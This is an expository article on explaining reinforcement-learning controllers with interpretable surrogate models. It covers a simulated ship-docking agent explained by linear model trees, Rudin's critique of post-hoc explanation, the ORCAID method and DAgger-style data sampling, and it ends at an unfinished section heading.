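# Explaining a reinforcement learning agent with a second, interpretable model while the original policy stays in control

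## Why leave the neural policy in control and explain it with a second model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In many recent systems, a neural network stores what the agent has learned. Engineers can see what the agent does but cannot easily tell why, because each action depends on many thousands of interacting weights. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that studies this problem. One of its methods leaves the network in control and runs a second, simpler model beside it, which receives the same inputs and produces an explanation of each action.

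*Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2022) describes the most fully documented example, a simulated ship that docks itself in a model of Trondheim harbour, starting up to 400 metres from the quay. At every time step, the neural network receives nine numbers. Two give the distance to the berthing point along the ship's own axes, and a third gives the difference between the ship's heading and the heading it should have at the quay. Three more give the forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. Another two give the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle, and the ninth indicates whether the ship is touching an obstacle. The network then computes five commands: a force and an angle for each of the two swivelling stern thrusters, and a sideways force for the fixed bow thruster.

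The nine numbers together are the *state* of the system, and each number is a *feature*. The *policy* is the function that maps a state to an action, here the five commands. A *rollout* is one recorded run of a policy in its environment, a sequence of states and actions. The agent's *return* is the total reward it collects in an episode.

Rørvik trained the policy for a 2020 master's thesis using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy in a single update. The network has two hidden layers of 400 units and about 165,000 weights, and training converged after about 6 million interactions with the simulator. The reward increased as the ship approached the berthing point and, once the ship was near, as it turned to the correct heading. Getting close to an obstacle reduced the reward, and hitting one reduced it greatly. The reward did not account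 for shipping collision regulations or harbour speed limits, so the policy is a research controller rather than a product.

A *surrogate* is a simpler model that imitates a policy. Gjærum and her co-authors fitted a linear model tree to the docking policy as a surrogate. The tree sorts states into regions by yes-or-no tests on single features and applies a linear equation in each region. It receives the same state as the network and computes its own five commands, but only the network's commands reach the thrusters. The tree's equation gives each feature a share of the credit for the action, and these shares are the explanation. A surrogate that runs beside the policy without acting on the system is an *explainer*.

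### Three places for a readable model

The docking tree could have been used differently. A readable model can control the system from the start, replace a network after learning to imitate it, or only explain the network while the network stays in control.

| Arrangement | What controls the system | What the explanation describes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable controller from the start | The readable model | The controller | Training is harder, and the controller may do the task less well |
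| Surrogate in place of the network | The surrogate | The controller now in use, though not the network it copied | The copy may perform worse, or behave in ways the network never did |
| Explainer beside the network | The network | The explainer | The explainer may predict a different action, or the right action from the wrong features |

Most researchers who want an interpretable policy have tried to learn one directly. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 54 works that directly learn policies in forms such as rules, decision trees and equations, and 34 that fit a surrogate to an opaque policy. The gap is somewhat smaller among works that focus on interpretability, because 20 of the 54 concern policies that break a task into subtasks, and only 12 of those 20 have that focus.

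Decision trees are difficult to learn directly. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which needs a function that responds smoothly to small changes in its parameters, and a tree of hard if-then tests does not respond smoothly. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the workarounds up to that date. Some researchers grew trees greedily, while others re-learned the whole tree from scratch as the policy improved, which is slow and may never converge. Neither approach had matched deep learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes a newer remedy that replaces each hard test with a smooth one, trains the soft tree by gradient descent, and then hardens it into an ordinary tree, with some loss of performance. Another gives the agent extra actions that build the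 tree, such as choosing the feature for the next branch.

### The case for letting the surrogate take over

The argument for replacing a good network with a good surrogate of it is that the surrogate's explanations would then be true of the controller by construction. An engineer asked why the ship turned could point to the tests the state passed and the equation that produced the command, and these would be the whole mechanism.

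*Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that a tree that behaved as well as the PPO policy could replace it entirely, and that the tree's feature attributions would then be guaranteed to be correct. *Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees*, a Norwegian University of Science and Technology thesis on a related task, also suggests that linear model trees might replace opaque agents if an expert is satisfied with the trees' behavior and transparency.

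Gjærum and her co-authors kept the network in control because it docked better than any of their trees. Even when both reached the berth from the same starting point, a tree could take a different route and collect a lower return. Using a tree would also have made the policy only partly readable, since trees of this kind had hundreds of leaves. An engineer can follow one path through such a tree, but nobody can keep the whole tree in mind.

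A subtler risk arises when a surrogate performs well. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, replaced a neural controller with a decision tree on the cart-pole, a standard test problem in which a cart moves back and forth to keep a hinged pole upright. The state has four features (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity), and the action is a push of any strength between −3 and 3. The agent earns one point for each step on which the pole stays within about 0.21 radians of vertical, and 1,000 steps count as success. The neural controller, with two hidden layers of 256 units, scored 1,000 in every evaluation episode.

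To train the tree, Al-Tamari and Kadour recorded the network while adding random noise to its actions, so that the pole came close to falling and the data included recoveries. They also built a fifth feature by hand, "pole urgency", which adds the pole's angle to a multiple of its angular velocity. An ordinary tree tests one feature at a time, so it can only split the state space parallel to its axes. Testing the combined feature splits the space diagonally, which let them keep the tree to a depth of seven. The finished tree balanced the pole for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes.

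Yet the tree balanced the pole differently from the network, which held the pole almost still with small, graded pushes. The tree could choose only among a fixed set of force levels, one per leaf, so it switched rapidly between pushing left and right while the pole swung between two angles on either side of vertical. Al-Tamari and Kadour point out that this switching could wear out real hardware. The return did not reflect the problem because the reward depended only on whether the pole stayed up.

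The study is a small master's seminar project, carried out entirely in simulation on a toy problem. Its 50 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of around 5 per cent. Al-Tamari and Kadour plot the tree's switching and its match to the network, but give no figure for either. They also describe swings of about ±0.5 radians as safely inside a failure limit of ±0.209 radians, which is impossible. They claim that the result mathematically proves stability, but 50 simulated episodes cannot prove that. The switching does follow from the design, because a tree with a constant in each leaf has to jump from one force to another. The docking trees have an equation in each leaf, so they can vary a command smoothly within a leaf's region, but Gjærum and colleagues still saw abrupt changes whenever the ship passed from one region to the next.

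Such jumps do no mechanical harm when the second model only explains, because the thrusters still receive the network's smooth commands. They do make the explanations flicker, which is a nuisance for readers.

### What the explainer buys, and Rudin's objection

Keeping the network in control preserves its performance, but the explanation describes the second model rather than the network. Milani and colleagues observe that this is still true when the surrogate performs reasonably well and matches the network reasonably closely. A method for live operation also has to deliver explanations in real time and handle large, continuous ranges of inputs and outputs, according to *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (2022), a follow-up to the docking work. A fitted tree can do this, which is a good part of its appeal.

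The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case against this arrangement in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that, for decisions with serious consequences, people should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Explanations, she writes, "must be wrong". If an explanation reproduced the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original, so a separate explanation of a truly opaque model has to differ from it somewhere. If the two agree on 90 per cent of cases, 10 per cent of the explanations are wrong, and a person who cannot tell which ones has no ground for trusting any particular explanation or the black box. More can also go wrong in practice, since engineers have two models to troubleshoot.

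Rudin's argument that an explainer that is wrong somewhere can't be trusted anywhere depends on not knowing where it is wrong. On the docking ship, software can locate some of the errors as the ship moves, because the policy and the explainer both compute five commands from the same state at every step and their outputs can be compared. Gjærum and colleagues suggest alerting a human overseer when the two differ widely. Rudin's objection is therefore somewhat weaker for an explainer that runs alongside the policy.

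But comparing commands catches only one kind of error. Rudin's more damaging point is that a second model can match the first one's outputs and still give a false explanation of them. Suppose a model uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. In the American data she discusses, both features correlate with race, so a second model could predict the first one's outputs quite accurately from race. A judge would then read that the prediction was high because the person is black, even though the first model did not use race.

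*Fidelity* is how closely the explainer's predicted actions match the policy's actions on a stated set of states. *Faithfulness* is whether an explanation identifies what the policy's action depends on. Running both models on the same states measures fidelity, but high fidelity does not establish faithfulness. The literature often blurs the two. Milani and colleagues define fidelity as how faithful an explanation is to the true prediction. Gjærum and colleagues wanted their tree to be a faithful explanation model, but fitted it by minimising the squared difference between its actions and the network's, which targets fidelity. The docking state also has correlated features. The berthing point lies at the quay, which is itself an obstacle, so the distances to both shrink together as the ship comes in. The tree could use one distance where the network relies on the other, and its commands might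 still closely match the network's.

Rudin also disputes the premise that opaque models perform better. Where data consist of meaningful, structured features, she finds little difference in performance between complicated and simple methods. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results let the team correct the data and improve the predictions by more than that. She also reports that a three-rule model using age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score widely used in American courts.

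### Replies to the objection

Defenders of opaque models first point to performance. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports that inherently interpretable algorithms cannot adequately model many real problems. It also cites an argument from clinical medicine that doctors should use whatever technology gives patients the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. By the same reasoning, a ship controller that hits the quay less often is worth some loss of interpretability.

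That reply may not apply to docking, because Rudin's evidence comes from one-off predictions, and a controller's small errors can build up over hundreds of steps. On the other hand, the docking inputs are nine named physical quantities, the kind of input for which she expects simple models to do well. The trees that performed worse than the docking network were fitted to imitate it, without using the reward, so their shortfall is weak evidence about what a readable controller trained on the reward could do. Methods for training such a controller have also improved. Al-Tamari and Kadour credit 2024 work by Vos and Verwer with showing that decision trees can match neural networks. The performance argument for keeping the neural policy therefore has to be made separately for each task, by training a serious interpretable alternative and comparing the two.

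Another objection to Rudin's alternative, from *No silver bullet*, is that interpretable models have no rigorous definition and themselves need explaining. The docking trees support this to a degree. Gjærum and colleagues build their explanations from the equation in the leaf and leave out the tests that led there. They accept that those tests matter, but omit them partly because a path through a tree can include tests that are irrelevant to the outcome. So even if a tree were in control, somebody would have to decide which parts of it count as the reason for an action. That is still a better position than Rudin's opponents are in, because every part of the tree can be inspected.

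Another reason to leave the original network in control is that its operator may have tested it over many runs, and perhaps had it approved. What the operator learned about its behaviour does not carry over to a copy. The cart-pole tree, for example, passed the same test as the network but would have needed a new assessment of mechanical wear. An explainer that issues no commands leaves the tested behaviour unchanged. It needs its own checks, especially if a crew will act on what it displays, but a fault in it cannot by itself move the ship.

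European law adds a modest demand for explanation. Article 13(3) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in *Article 13 transparency and provision of information to deployers*, requires providers of high-risk systems to describe, "where applicable", the system's capabilities "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output". On its face, the clause requires providers to describe the explanatory functions a system has, not to add an explainer. The duty does not apply yet. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council's amending regulation of 8 July 2026, sets the start at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and at 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. It is uncertain how many controllers the duty will reach, because the same regulation narrows the notion of a safety function and excludes systems intended solely for automation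 or user assistance. High-risk systems already on the market generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly after the start date. Replacing a neural policy with a decision tree looks more like such a change than adding a model that controls nothing.

The remaining reply is that an incomplete explanation can still be useful. Gjærum and colleagues present feature attributions as only one component of the technical assurance of a ship, not as a full explanation. They also argue that the explanations remain useful even for episodes in which the network docked and the tree, steering by itself, crashed, because the two had behaved very similarly. Similar behaviour is not enough to support that conclusion. It is evidence of fidelity, but the usefulness of an attribution also depends on faithfulness. Their later paper calls the visualised attributions a step towards understanding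 the model, "or at least trusting" it, but Rudin fears trust without understanding. Milani and colleagues similarly warn that plausible verbal rationalisations of an agent's behaviour may raise trust without any basis in how the agent decides.

Rudin would call an explainer's outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of "explanations", which is a more modest claim that they could meet. In this sense, the docking tree shows a developer which features are associated with the network's commands in states like the current one. If the tree gives speed almost no weight close to the quay, the developer can test whether the network does the same by changing the speed in its input and seeing whether the commands change.

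## Choosing and fitting the interpretable model

An explainer that runs beside a policy has to finish before the next command is due, which a tree can easily do. To explain one state, the deepest docking tree runs at most sixteen yes-or-no tests and then evaluates five short equations, which takes about forty multiplications. The network needs about 165,000 multiplications to compute its five commands. Gjærum and colleagues chose a tree partly because popular methods such as SHAP repeatedly alter a model's inputs and recompute its outputs for every action they explain, which can be too slow for a robot.

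The explainer also needs inputs that people can name. A crew member can understand a test on forward speed. If the policy receives a camera image instead, a tree fitted to the same input would test the brightness of single pixels, and people could learn little from that. Another program first has to turn the image into named quantities, such as the position of a nearby boat. The explainer and the policy then receive different inputs. Mistakes in the conversion end up in the explanation, and the policy may be reacting to something in the image that the named quantities leave out.

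The docking policy's five commands depend on one another, so the explainer should cover all of them. A stern thruster's angle has no effect when the thruster's force is zero, so an explainer that covered only the angle could produce a detailed explanation of a command that made no difference. Quite different combinations of forces and angles can also produce the same push on the ship.

Retraining changes the policy, so engineers have to refit the explainer each time. Fitting time therefore matters more than it would for a model that is fitted only once.

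### Models that answer different questions

An ordinary decision tree has a fixed command in each leaf. It shows which conditions led to the command. For example, it can show that the thruster pushed backwards because the ship was within 30 metres of the berth and moving forward. The tree cannot explain why the thruster pushes slightly harder than a moment before.

A linear model tree has a linear equation in each leaf, so its output can vary with the features within that leaf. Oblique rules test a weighted sum of several features, such as "pole urgency" in the cart-pole tree. A few of these tests can describe a region that would take an ordinary tree dozens of tests.

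All of these models describe a single moment, but someone supervising a ship may care more about what it will do next. A graph of abstract states can show this. It groups similar states into nodes and connects them with arrows showing how often the policy moves from one group to another. A graph for docking might have nodes for approaching, turning and holding position.

In *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) instead use a tree to forecast what a policy will do from one starting state. Each node is an action the policy may take, and the branches below it lead to the actions that may follow. They designed the method for people who approve an agent's recommendations before anyone carries them out, such as analysts responding to a cyberattack.

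To build the tree, the algorithm uses a simulator to move many copies of the current situation forward one step under the policy's chosen action. Chance events send the copies to different states, and the algorithm groups them by the action the policy would take next. Suppose a policy is distributing vaccines and the simulator runs 100 copies. After the first step, the policy would supply city A in 70 copies, city B in 25 and city C in 5. The algorithm first tries a single group, which would wrongly predict city A for 30 copies. With two groups, one for city A and one for city B, the prediction is wrong only for the 5 city C copies.

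The algorithm adds groups until the mismatch falls below a limit or the number of groups reaches a maximum, both set by the user. For a policy that estimates the value of each action, the mismatch is the reward it expects to lose by taking the group's action instead of its own choice. The algorithm then repeats the process from each group that still has enough copies. The finished tree shows the probability of each sequence of actions, the reward the policy expects, and examples of the states that lead to each action.

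This works best for policies that choose from a short list of actions, such as the eight in the vaccine task. The docking policy issues five continuous commands and would almost never issue the same set in two different states, so the copies would not fall into natural groups. The simulated ship also moves without external forces such as wind, so unless the policy acted at random, every copy would follow the same route and the tree would have one branch.

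The forecast can also be wrong if the real system reaches a state that the simulations missed. Mern and colleagues can guarantee that the agent stays on the tree only by restricting the policy to the tree's actions at every step, but the tree would then limit what the agent does as well as explain it.

### Building a linear model tree

Each training example for a docking tree consists of a state and the five commands that the network issues in it. Finding the tree that best matches these examples is NP-complete, and no known method solves large cases of such problems in a reasonable time. Gjærum and colleagues therefore build the tree greedily, choosing each split for its immediate benefit.

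The equation for one command has the form

command = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + c

where the x's are the features, the w's are their coefficients and c is a constant. There are eight features instead of nine because the later docking trees leave out the contact flag, which mattered only while the network was training. Ordinary least squares finds the coefficients and constant that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the equation's commands and the network's.

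To split a region, the algorithm tries evenly spaced thresholds between the lowest and highest values of each feature. At each threshold, it divides the data in two, fits new equations to both parts and adds up their errors. It keeps the feature and threshold with the lowest total error, provided that each part has enough data. Trying a threshold between every pair of neighbouring values would be more thorough, but very slow on a large dataset.

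A small example shows why the equations help. Suppose that at distances of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 metres from the berth, the network sets a thruster to 0, 25, 50, 50 and 50 kilonewtons. A single straight line through all five points leaves a total squared error of 437.5. Splitting the points at 25 metres and fitting a line to each side reduces the error to 187.5. Splitting at 75 metres reduces it to zero, because the points on each side lie on a straight line. An ordinary tree's best split is also at 75 metres, but it predicts the average on each side, 12.5 and 50, which leaves an error of 312.5.

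The docking tree has to do this for five commands at once. Gjærum and colleagues built one tree with five equations in each leaf, because building five trees would have taken much longer. They judged each split by the average error across the commands. This required putting the commands on a common scale first, since some are forces in kilonewtons and others are angles in degrees. A single tree also uses the same regions for all five commands, which makes them easier to read together. However, averaging the error may favor a split that helps all five commands a little over one that helps a single command a lot.

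The algorithm then chooses which leaf to split next. Gjærum and colleagues write that they base this choice on how much a split would reduce the error, but their printed formula picks the leaf whose two parts would still have the largest error after the split. Splitting that leaf may reduce the error very little, so anyone rebuilding the method would have to decide whether to follow the text or the formula.

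The tree stops growing when it reaches a maximum number of leaves. The earlier implementation from which it was adapted used a maximum depth. Limiting leaves instead of depth lets the tree grow unevenly, with many small regions near the quay, where the ship's manoeuvres are complicated, and a few large ones in open water. In the first docking tree, which had 681 leaves, some leaves were 5 tests from the top and others were 15.

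Greedy search can miss a split that helps only after a poor one. Suppose a command is positive when two features have the same sign and negative when their signs differ. If the data are symmetrical around zero, an ordinary tree gains nothing from its first split on either feature, although two levels of splits would reproduce the command exactly. A linear model tree can still fail on more complicated patterns, but it does better here because, after the first split, the command rises with the other feature in one half of the data and falls with it in the other.

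Gjærum and colleagues add randomness to reduce this problem. They shift the thresholds slightly and vary each candidate leaf's score by up to 2 per cent, so that repeated runs produce different trees and they can keep the best. The tree is still vulnerable to bad data, because one extreme value stretches the whole threshold grid. With 40 intervals, a range of 400 metres gives a threshold every 10 metres, but a single stray reading of 4,000 metres would widen the spacing to 100 metres.

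### Choosing the order of the splits

In their second study, Gjærum and colleagues restricted which features the algorithm could use for a split. It first looks for a split on the ship's position relative to the berth and its heading error. If none of these splits is good enough, it tries the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle. It tries the ship's forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn last. The researchers chose this order to match the logic of ship guidance systems.

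The size of the tree and the features it uses depend on how much a split must reduce the error to be accepted. Fitting separate equations to two parts of the data can never increase the total squared error on that data, so if any reduction were enough, almost any split on position would be accepted. The obstacle and speed features would then have little chance of being used. If the required reduction is too large, the tree stops growing before it has captured the policy's behaviour.

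Searching fewer features made the trees faster to build. A tree with 10 leaves took 52.75 seconds instead of 74.75, and one with 50 leaves took 117.91 seconds instead of 171.45, a saving of about 30 per cent in both cases. Gjærum and colleagues saved more time because they found they no longer needed to collect new data and rebuild the tree ten times, as the earlier method did.

The ordered trees were also more accurate. One with 100 leaves matched the network more closely on all five commands than an unordered tree with 467. Fixing the order cannot improve the next split, because it gives the algorithm fewer options. Presumably, splitting on position first creates regions in which later splits and equations work better. Gjærum and colleagues recommend testing other orders but did not do so themselves, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from this particular order.

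The order also places similar features close together, which makes it easier to find the part of the tree that applies to a given situation. But the engineers put the position tests near the top, so their placement is not evidence that the network uses position before speed.

### Why diagonal boundaries are expensive

Gjærum and colleagues split their trees on single features only, because diagonal boundaries are harder to read and take much longer to find. But diagonal boundaries can make a tree far smaller.

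Suppose a policy uses two features, each between 0 and 1, and pushes right when their sum is greater than 1 and left otherwise. One diagonal test reproduces this policy exactly, but an ordinary tree, which tests one feature at a time, has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. With one test, the best it can do is cut the square of possible inputs in half, which gets a quarter of the square wrong. The best staircase with m tests leaves m + 1 small triangles between the steps and the diagonal, with a combined area of 1/(2(m + 1)). The tree therefore needs 9 tests to reduce the error to 5 per cent and 49 to reduce it to 1 per cent. The number of tests needed rises steeply when the sum includes more features.

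Equations in the leaves solve part of this problem. If a thruster's force rises steadily with the sum of two features, one equation covers the whole square without any tests. The staircase comes back when the policy changes its behaviour along a diagonal line, as neural networks tend to do. Each of the 400 units in the docking network's first hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the features and outputs zero when the sum is negative, so its boundary is usually diagonal.

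### ORCAID

*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) uses diagonal boundaries and keeps linear equations in the leaves. Each boundary is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a straight line in a space with many dimensions. A threshold on one feature can be chosen from a simple grid, but there are far too many possible hyperplanes to search this way.

ORCAID begins its search by compressing the features into a smaller set of combinations that preserve most of the variation in the data. It then picks a few recorded states at random and computes the hyperplane through them. It does this many times in parallel, fits equations on both sides of each hyperplane, and keeps the hyperplane with the lowest error. If the error is still too high, an evolutionary algorithm refines the hyperplane by repeatedly combining candidates and keeping the better ones. Finally, ORCAID translates the result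 back into the original features. It keeps tests on yes-or-no features, such as whether a lander's leg is touching the ground, separate.

After building the tree, ORCAID makes it smaller. In each leaf, it removes any feature whose coefficient is close to zero or whose removal barely increases the error. It then merges two neighbouring regions if sharing one equation for each command keeps the error below a set limit or makes neither region more than 5 per cent worse. Finally, it simplifies the logic that defines the merged regions, for instance by replacing "A and B, or A and not B" with "A".

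For Mountain Car, a test problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, this process produced two rules. In one region, the car's acceleration is 0.8 times its position plus 0.4. In the other, it is 0.6 times its position, minus 0.5 times its velocity, minus 0.9. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report that these rules performed as well as the original network.

ORCAID was compared with three other methods on nine simulated control tasks. The first was an ordinary decision tree. The second was Cubist, which is the closest of the three to the docking trees because it produces rules with single-feature tests and linear equations. The third was RuleFit, which adds yes-or-no rules to a single linear equation. Each result is an average over nine runs, with three surrogates for each of three networks.

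The table gives each surrogate's return when it controlled the system in place of the network, as a percentage of the network's return, followed by the surrogate's size. Size is the number of coefficients and conditions in the model.

| Task | ORCAID | Ordinary tree | Cubist | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98% / 24 | 99% / 185 | 97% / 49 | 82% / 61 |
| Pendulum | 92% / 59 | 93% / 1,625 | 95% / 250 | 60% / 43 |
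| Lunar Lander | 90% / 316 | 39% / 4,099 | 88% / 1,161 | 79% / 137 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84% / 19 | 85% / 848 | 82% / 27 | 78% / 61 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103% / 146 | 5% / 4,147 | 69% / 1,595 | 7% / 94 |
| Reacher | 80% / 457 | 56% / 3,328 | 81% / 4,820 | 42% / 212 |
| Swimmer | 90% / 62 | 95% / 2,384 | 101% / 2,761 | 87% / 109 |
| Hopper | 89% / 720 | 17% / 4,238 | 86% / 850 | 85% / 287 |
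| Half Cheetah | 78% / 3,215 | 47% / 6,032 | 85% / 7,500 | 46% / 721 |

ORCAID's models were smaller than the ordinary trees and the Cubist models on every task, often by a wide margin. The count somewhat overstates the size of ordinary trees, because it includes all the state's features for every leaf even though a leaf contains only a fixed command. That could not explain a gap as large as the one on Pendulum, where the tree was 27 times the size of ORCAID's model.

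ORCAID had the highest return on only three of the nine tasks, although Lopez-Miguel and colleagues write that it does at least as well as the other methods. Many of the differences are small, but on Swimmer, Cubist's return was 11 percentage points higher than ORCAID's. RuleFit produced smaller models than ORCAID on six tasks, and on Hopper it came within 4 points of ORCAID's return with a model less than half the size. ORCAID's return on Half Cheetah is reported as 78 per cent, but a more detailed table in the appendix gives 84 per cent for a model of the same depth and size.

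Fidelity matters more than return for an explainer. Cubist had a lower error than ORCAID on seven of the nine tasks and the same error on Inverted Double Pendulum. On Swimmer, Cubist's mean squared error was 0.036, compared with 0.059 for ORCAID. An engineer who wanted the closest match and showed users only one rule at a time might reasonably prefer Cubist, despite its size.

The comparison also depends on which version of each model the researchers selected. The Swimmer row compares a small ORCAID model with a very large Cubist model. The appendix includes versions of both that reached 95 per cent of the network's return with similar errors, and there the Cubist model was smaller, with a size of about 200 compared with 460 for ORCAID. On Inverted Pendulum, a Cubist model of size 4, made up of a single linear equation, matched the network's return with an error of 0.017, slightly above ORCAID's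 0.015. It therefore makes sense to try one equation for the whole state space before building a tree.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also removed parts of ORCAID to see what each contributed. Replacing the equations with fixed commands reduced the return on Pendulum from 92 to 78 per cent for a tree of the same depth. Leaving out the merging step hardly affected the return but increased the model's size from 59 to 69. They did not test ORCAID with single-feature splits and everything else unchanged, so the benefit of the diagonal boundaries is uncertain. Cubist offers a rough comparison, but it also differs in other ways, such as using a separate model for each command.

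Building an ORCAID model took about 20 seconds for Mountain Car and 30 minutes for Half Cheetah, which has 17 features and 6 commands. An ordinary tree took about 5 seconds and 15 seconds, respectively. These times include the repeated rounds of testing and retraining, and were measured on a cluster with four powerful graphics processors. Half an hour is acceptable for a policy that engineers retrain every few months, but inconvenient during development, when they may retrain it several times a day.

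### How large a model people can read

Gjærum and colleagues distinguish three kinds of transparency. A model is *simulatable* if a person can understand it as a whole, *decomposable* if a person can understand each of its parts, and *algorithmically transparent* if mathematical tools can analyse it. A linear model tree is decomposable and algorithmically transparent as long as its inputs and outputs are understandable. Whether it is also simulatable depends on its size.

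The best docking tree has 312 leaves. Each leaf has five equations with nine numbers each, so the tree contains 14,040 coefficients and constants, as well as 311 tests. That is less than a tenth of the number of weights in the network. For any one state, a reader needs to follow at most 12 tests and look at 45 numbers.

Gjærum and colleagues argue that accuracy should be the only consideration in choosing between their trees, since none was small enough to understand as a whole. That is sensible if people will only see the explanation for the current state. But a developer who wants to inspect the tree region by region might accept somewhat lower accuracy to use the 100-leaf tree, which has less than a third as much to read.

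Readability depends on more than the number of parameters. One of ORCAID's models for Pendulum, in which a motor has to swing a pole upright and hold it there, has only three tests and four equations. It fits on a few lines, whereas an ordinary tree for the same task takes more than 200, so ORCAID's model is much easier to survey as a whole. But its individual tests are harder to put into words. One checks whether 0.24 times a coordinate of the pole's tip plus 0.97 times the pole's angular velocity is at least 0.60, while each line of the ordinary tree compares one familiar quantity with a number.

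Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six large language models, rather than people, compare pairs of models by rating them on 15 questions and picking a winner. All six picked ORCAID over the ordinary tree on seven tasks, and they split evenly on Hopper and Half Cheetah. This is weak evidence of what a human reader would find clear. Several questions asked whether a model had too many regions or parameters, which favours smaller models, and the prompt always presented ORCAID as "Model A".

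Lopez-Miguel and colleagues gave a more convincing demonstration by using ORCAID's regions to find faults in the network. The Swimmer task involves a jointed body that should move equally well in mirror-image postures. They took a region from an ORCAID model, reversed the sign of a feature such as a joint's angle to get the mirror-image region, and used the original region's equations there instead of the network's commands. If the return rose, the network had probably failed to learn the symmetry.

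The researchers found such an improvement in two of nine runs with models that divided the states into only two regions. When they also tried deeper models, they found one in all nine runs, although the return rose by at most 2.5 per cent. Ordinary trees produced an improvement in eight of the nine runs but had to be deeper. In both cases, the researchers tested the idea by running the network itself, so the result did not depend on whether the surrogate had described the network correctly.

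## Sampling the states the explainer learns from

An engineer can easily get the commands for an explainer's training data, because the network computes them for any state. Choosing the states is harder. Gjærum and colleagues found that getting a balanced set of states was the most important and most challenging part of building their first docking tree. A tree with a few hundred leaves cannot match the network everywhere. The total error guides its splits, and situations with few examples add little to that error, so the tree tends to fit them poorly.

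### The states that matter at run time

Let q be the distribution of states in the training data, and let ℓ(s) be the mismatch between the explainer's command and the policy's command in state s, such as the squared difference. Fitting the explainer makes the average of ℓ(s) over q small. However, people read explanations for the states the ship passes through while docking under the policy's control. The distribution of these states is usually written d_π, so these readers need the average of ℓ(s) over d_π to be small.

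The average mismatch over the training states can be far from the average during a docking. Suppose a tree's force is off by 1 kilonewton on average in open water and by 10 near the quay. If 95 per cent of the training states are in open water and the rest are near the quay, the average mismatch in training is 1.45 kilonewtons. If the ship then spends 60 per cent of a docking near the quay and the rest in open water, the average mismatch during that docking is 6.4 kilonewtons.

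The explainer issues no commands, so it does not affect d_π. If the tree computes the wrong force at step 10, the ship still moves under the network's force, and the state at step 11 is the same as if the tree had been right. If the tree replaced the network, its mistakes would affect where the ship went next, and its training data would need to cover the states it visited. Most of the sampling methods below come from work on replacing policies, so an engineer who uses one for an explainer should check that the reasons for it still apply.

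Some visited states are also less useful than others for training the explainer. A docking episode can last 2,500 steps, but the ship has usually reached the berth by step 800 and then cycles through nearly the same states. More than two-thirds of the states in a full-length recording would therefore come from after the ship's arrival. Gjærum and colleagues stopped their evaluation episodes at step 800 to keep these states from skewing the results. The same cut makes sense for training data, since few people need explanations of the agent's actions once the ship is holding still.

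### DAgger

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is the standard remedy for a surrogate that reaches unfamiliar states when it takes control. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). Plain imitation, the usual method before DAgger, fits the surrogate once to rollouts of the policy. A small mistake can then take the surrogate into a state the policy never visited, where it has no training examples and makes a larger mistake.

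DAgger works in rounds:

1. Run the policy, record its states and actions, and fit a first surrogate to them.
2. Let the surrogate control the system for several episodes and record the states it visits. In early rounds, the policy can take some of the steps so that a poor surrogate does not fail at once.
3. Feed each of those states to the policy and record the action it computes, without carrying the action out.
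4. Add these examples to the data from all earlier rounds and fit a new surrogate to the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the surrogate that performs best in a separate test.

Ross and his co-authors trained a surrogate to play a kart-racing game by plain imitation. It kept falling off the track no matter how many laps of data it received, because the laps were all alike. A surrogate trained with DAgger stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training.

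Their theory explains the difference. Suppose an episode lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. A surrogate trained by plain imitation chooses a different action from the policy in a fraction ε of the policy's visited states. If J is the expected total cost of an episode, then

J(surrogate) ≤ J(policy) + T²ε

The square appears because a wrong action at any one of the T steps can spoil every step after it. After enough rounds, DAgger finds a surrogate for which

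J(surrogate) ≤ J(policy) + uTε′ + a constant

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the policy takes over immediately afterwards, and ε′ is the lowest mismatch rate that any surrogate of the chosen kind could reach on the states collected over all the rounds. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT.

For an episode of 800 steps and a mismatch rate of 1 in 1,000, the bound on the extra cost of plain imitation is 640 out of a possible 800. If the policy can recover from any single mistake at a cost of at most 5, DAgger's bound at the same rate is 4 plus the constant. This comparison somewhat favors DAgger, because ε′ covers a more varied set of states than ε and will usually be higher. If a single wrong action can be fatal, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. Both bounds also count each action as either right or wrong,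 which suits discrete actions, such as left or right, better than continuous ones, such as a force in kilonewtons.

### How much of DAgger an explainer needs

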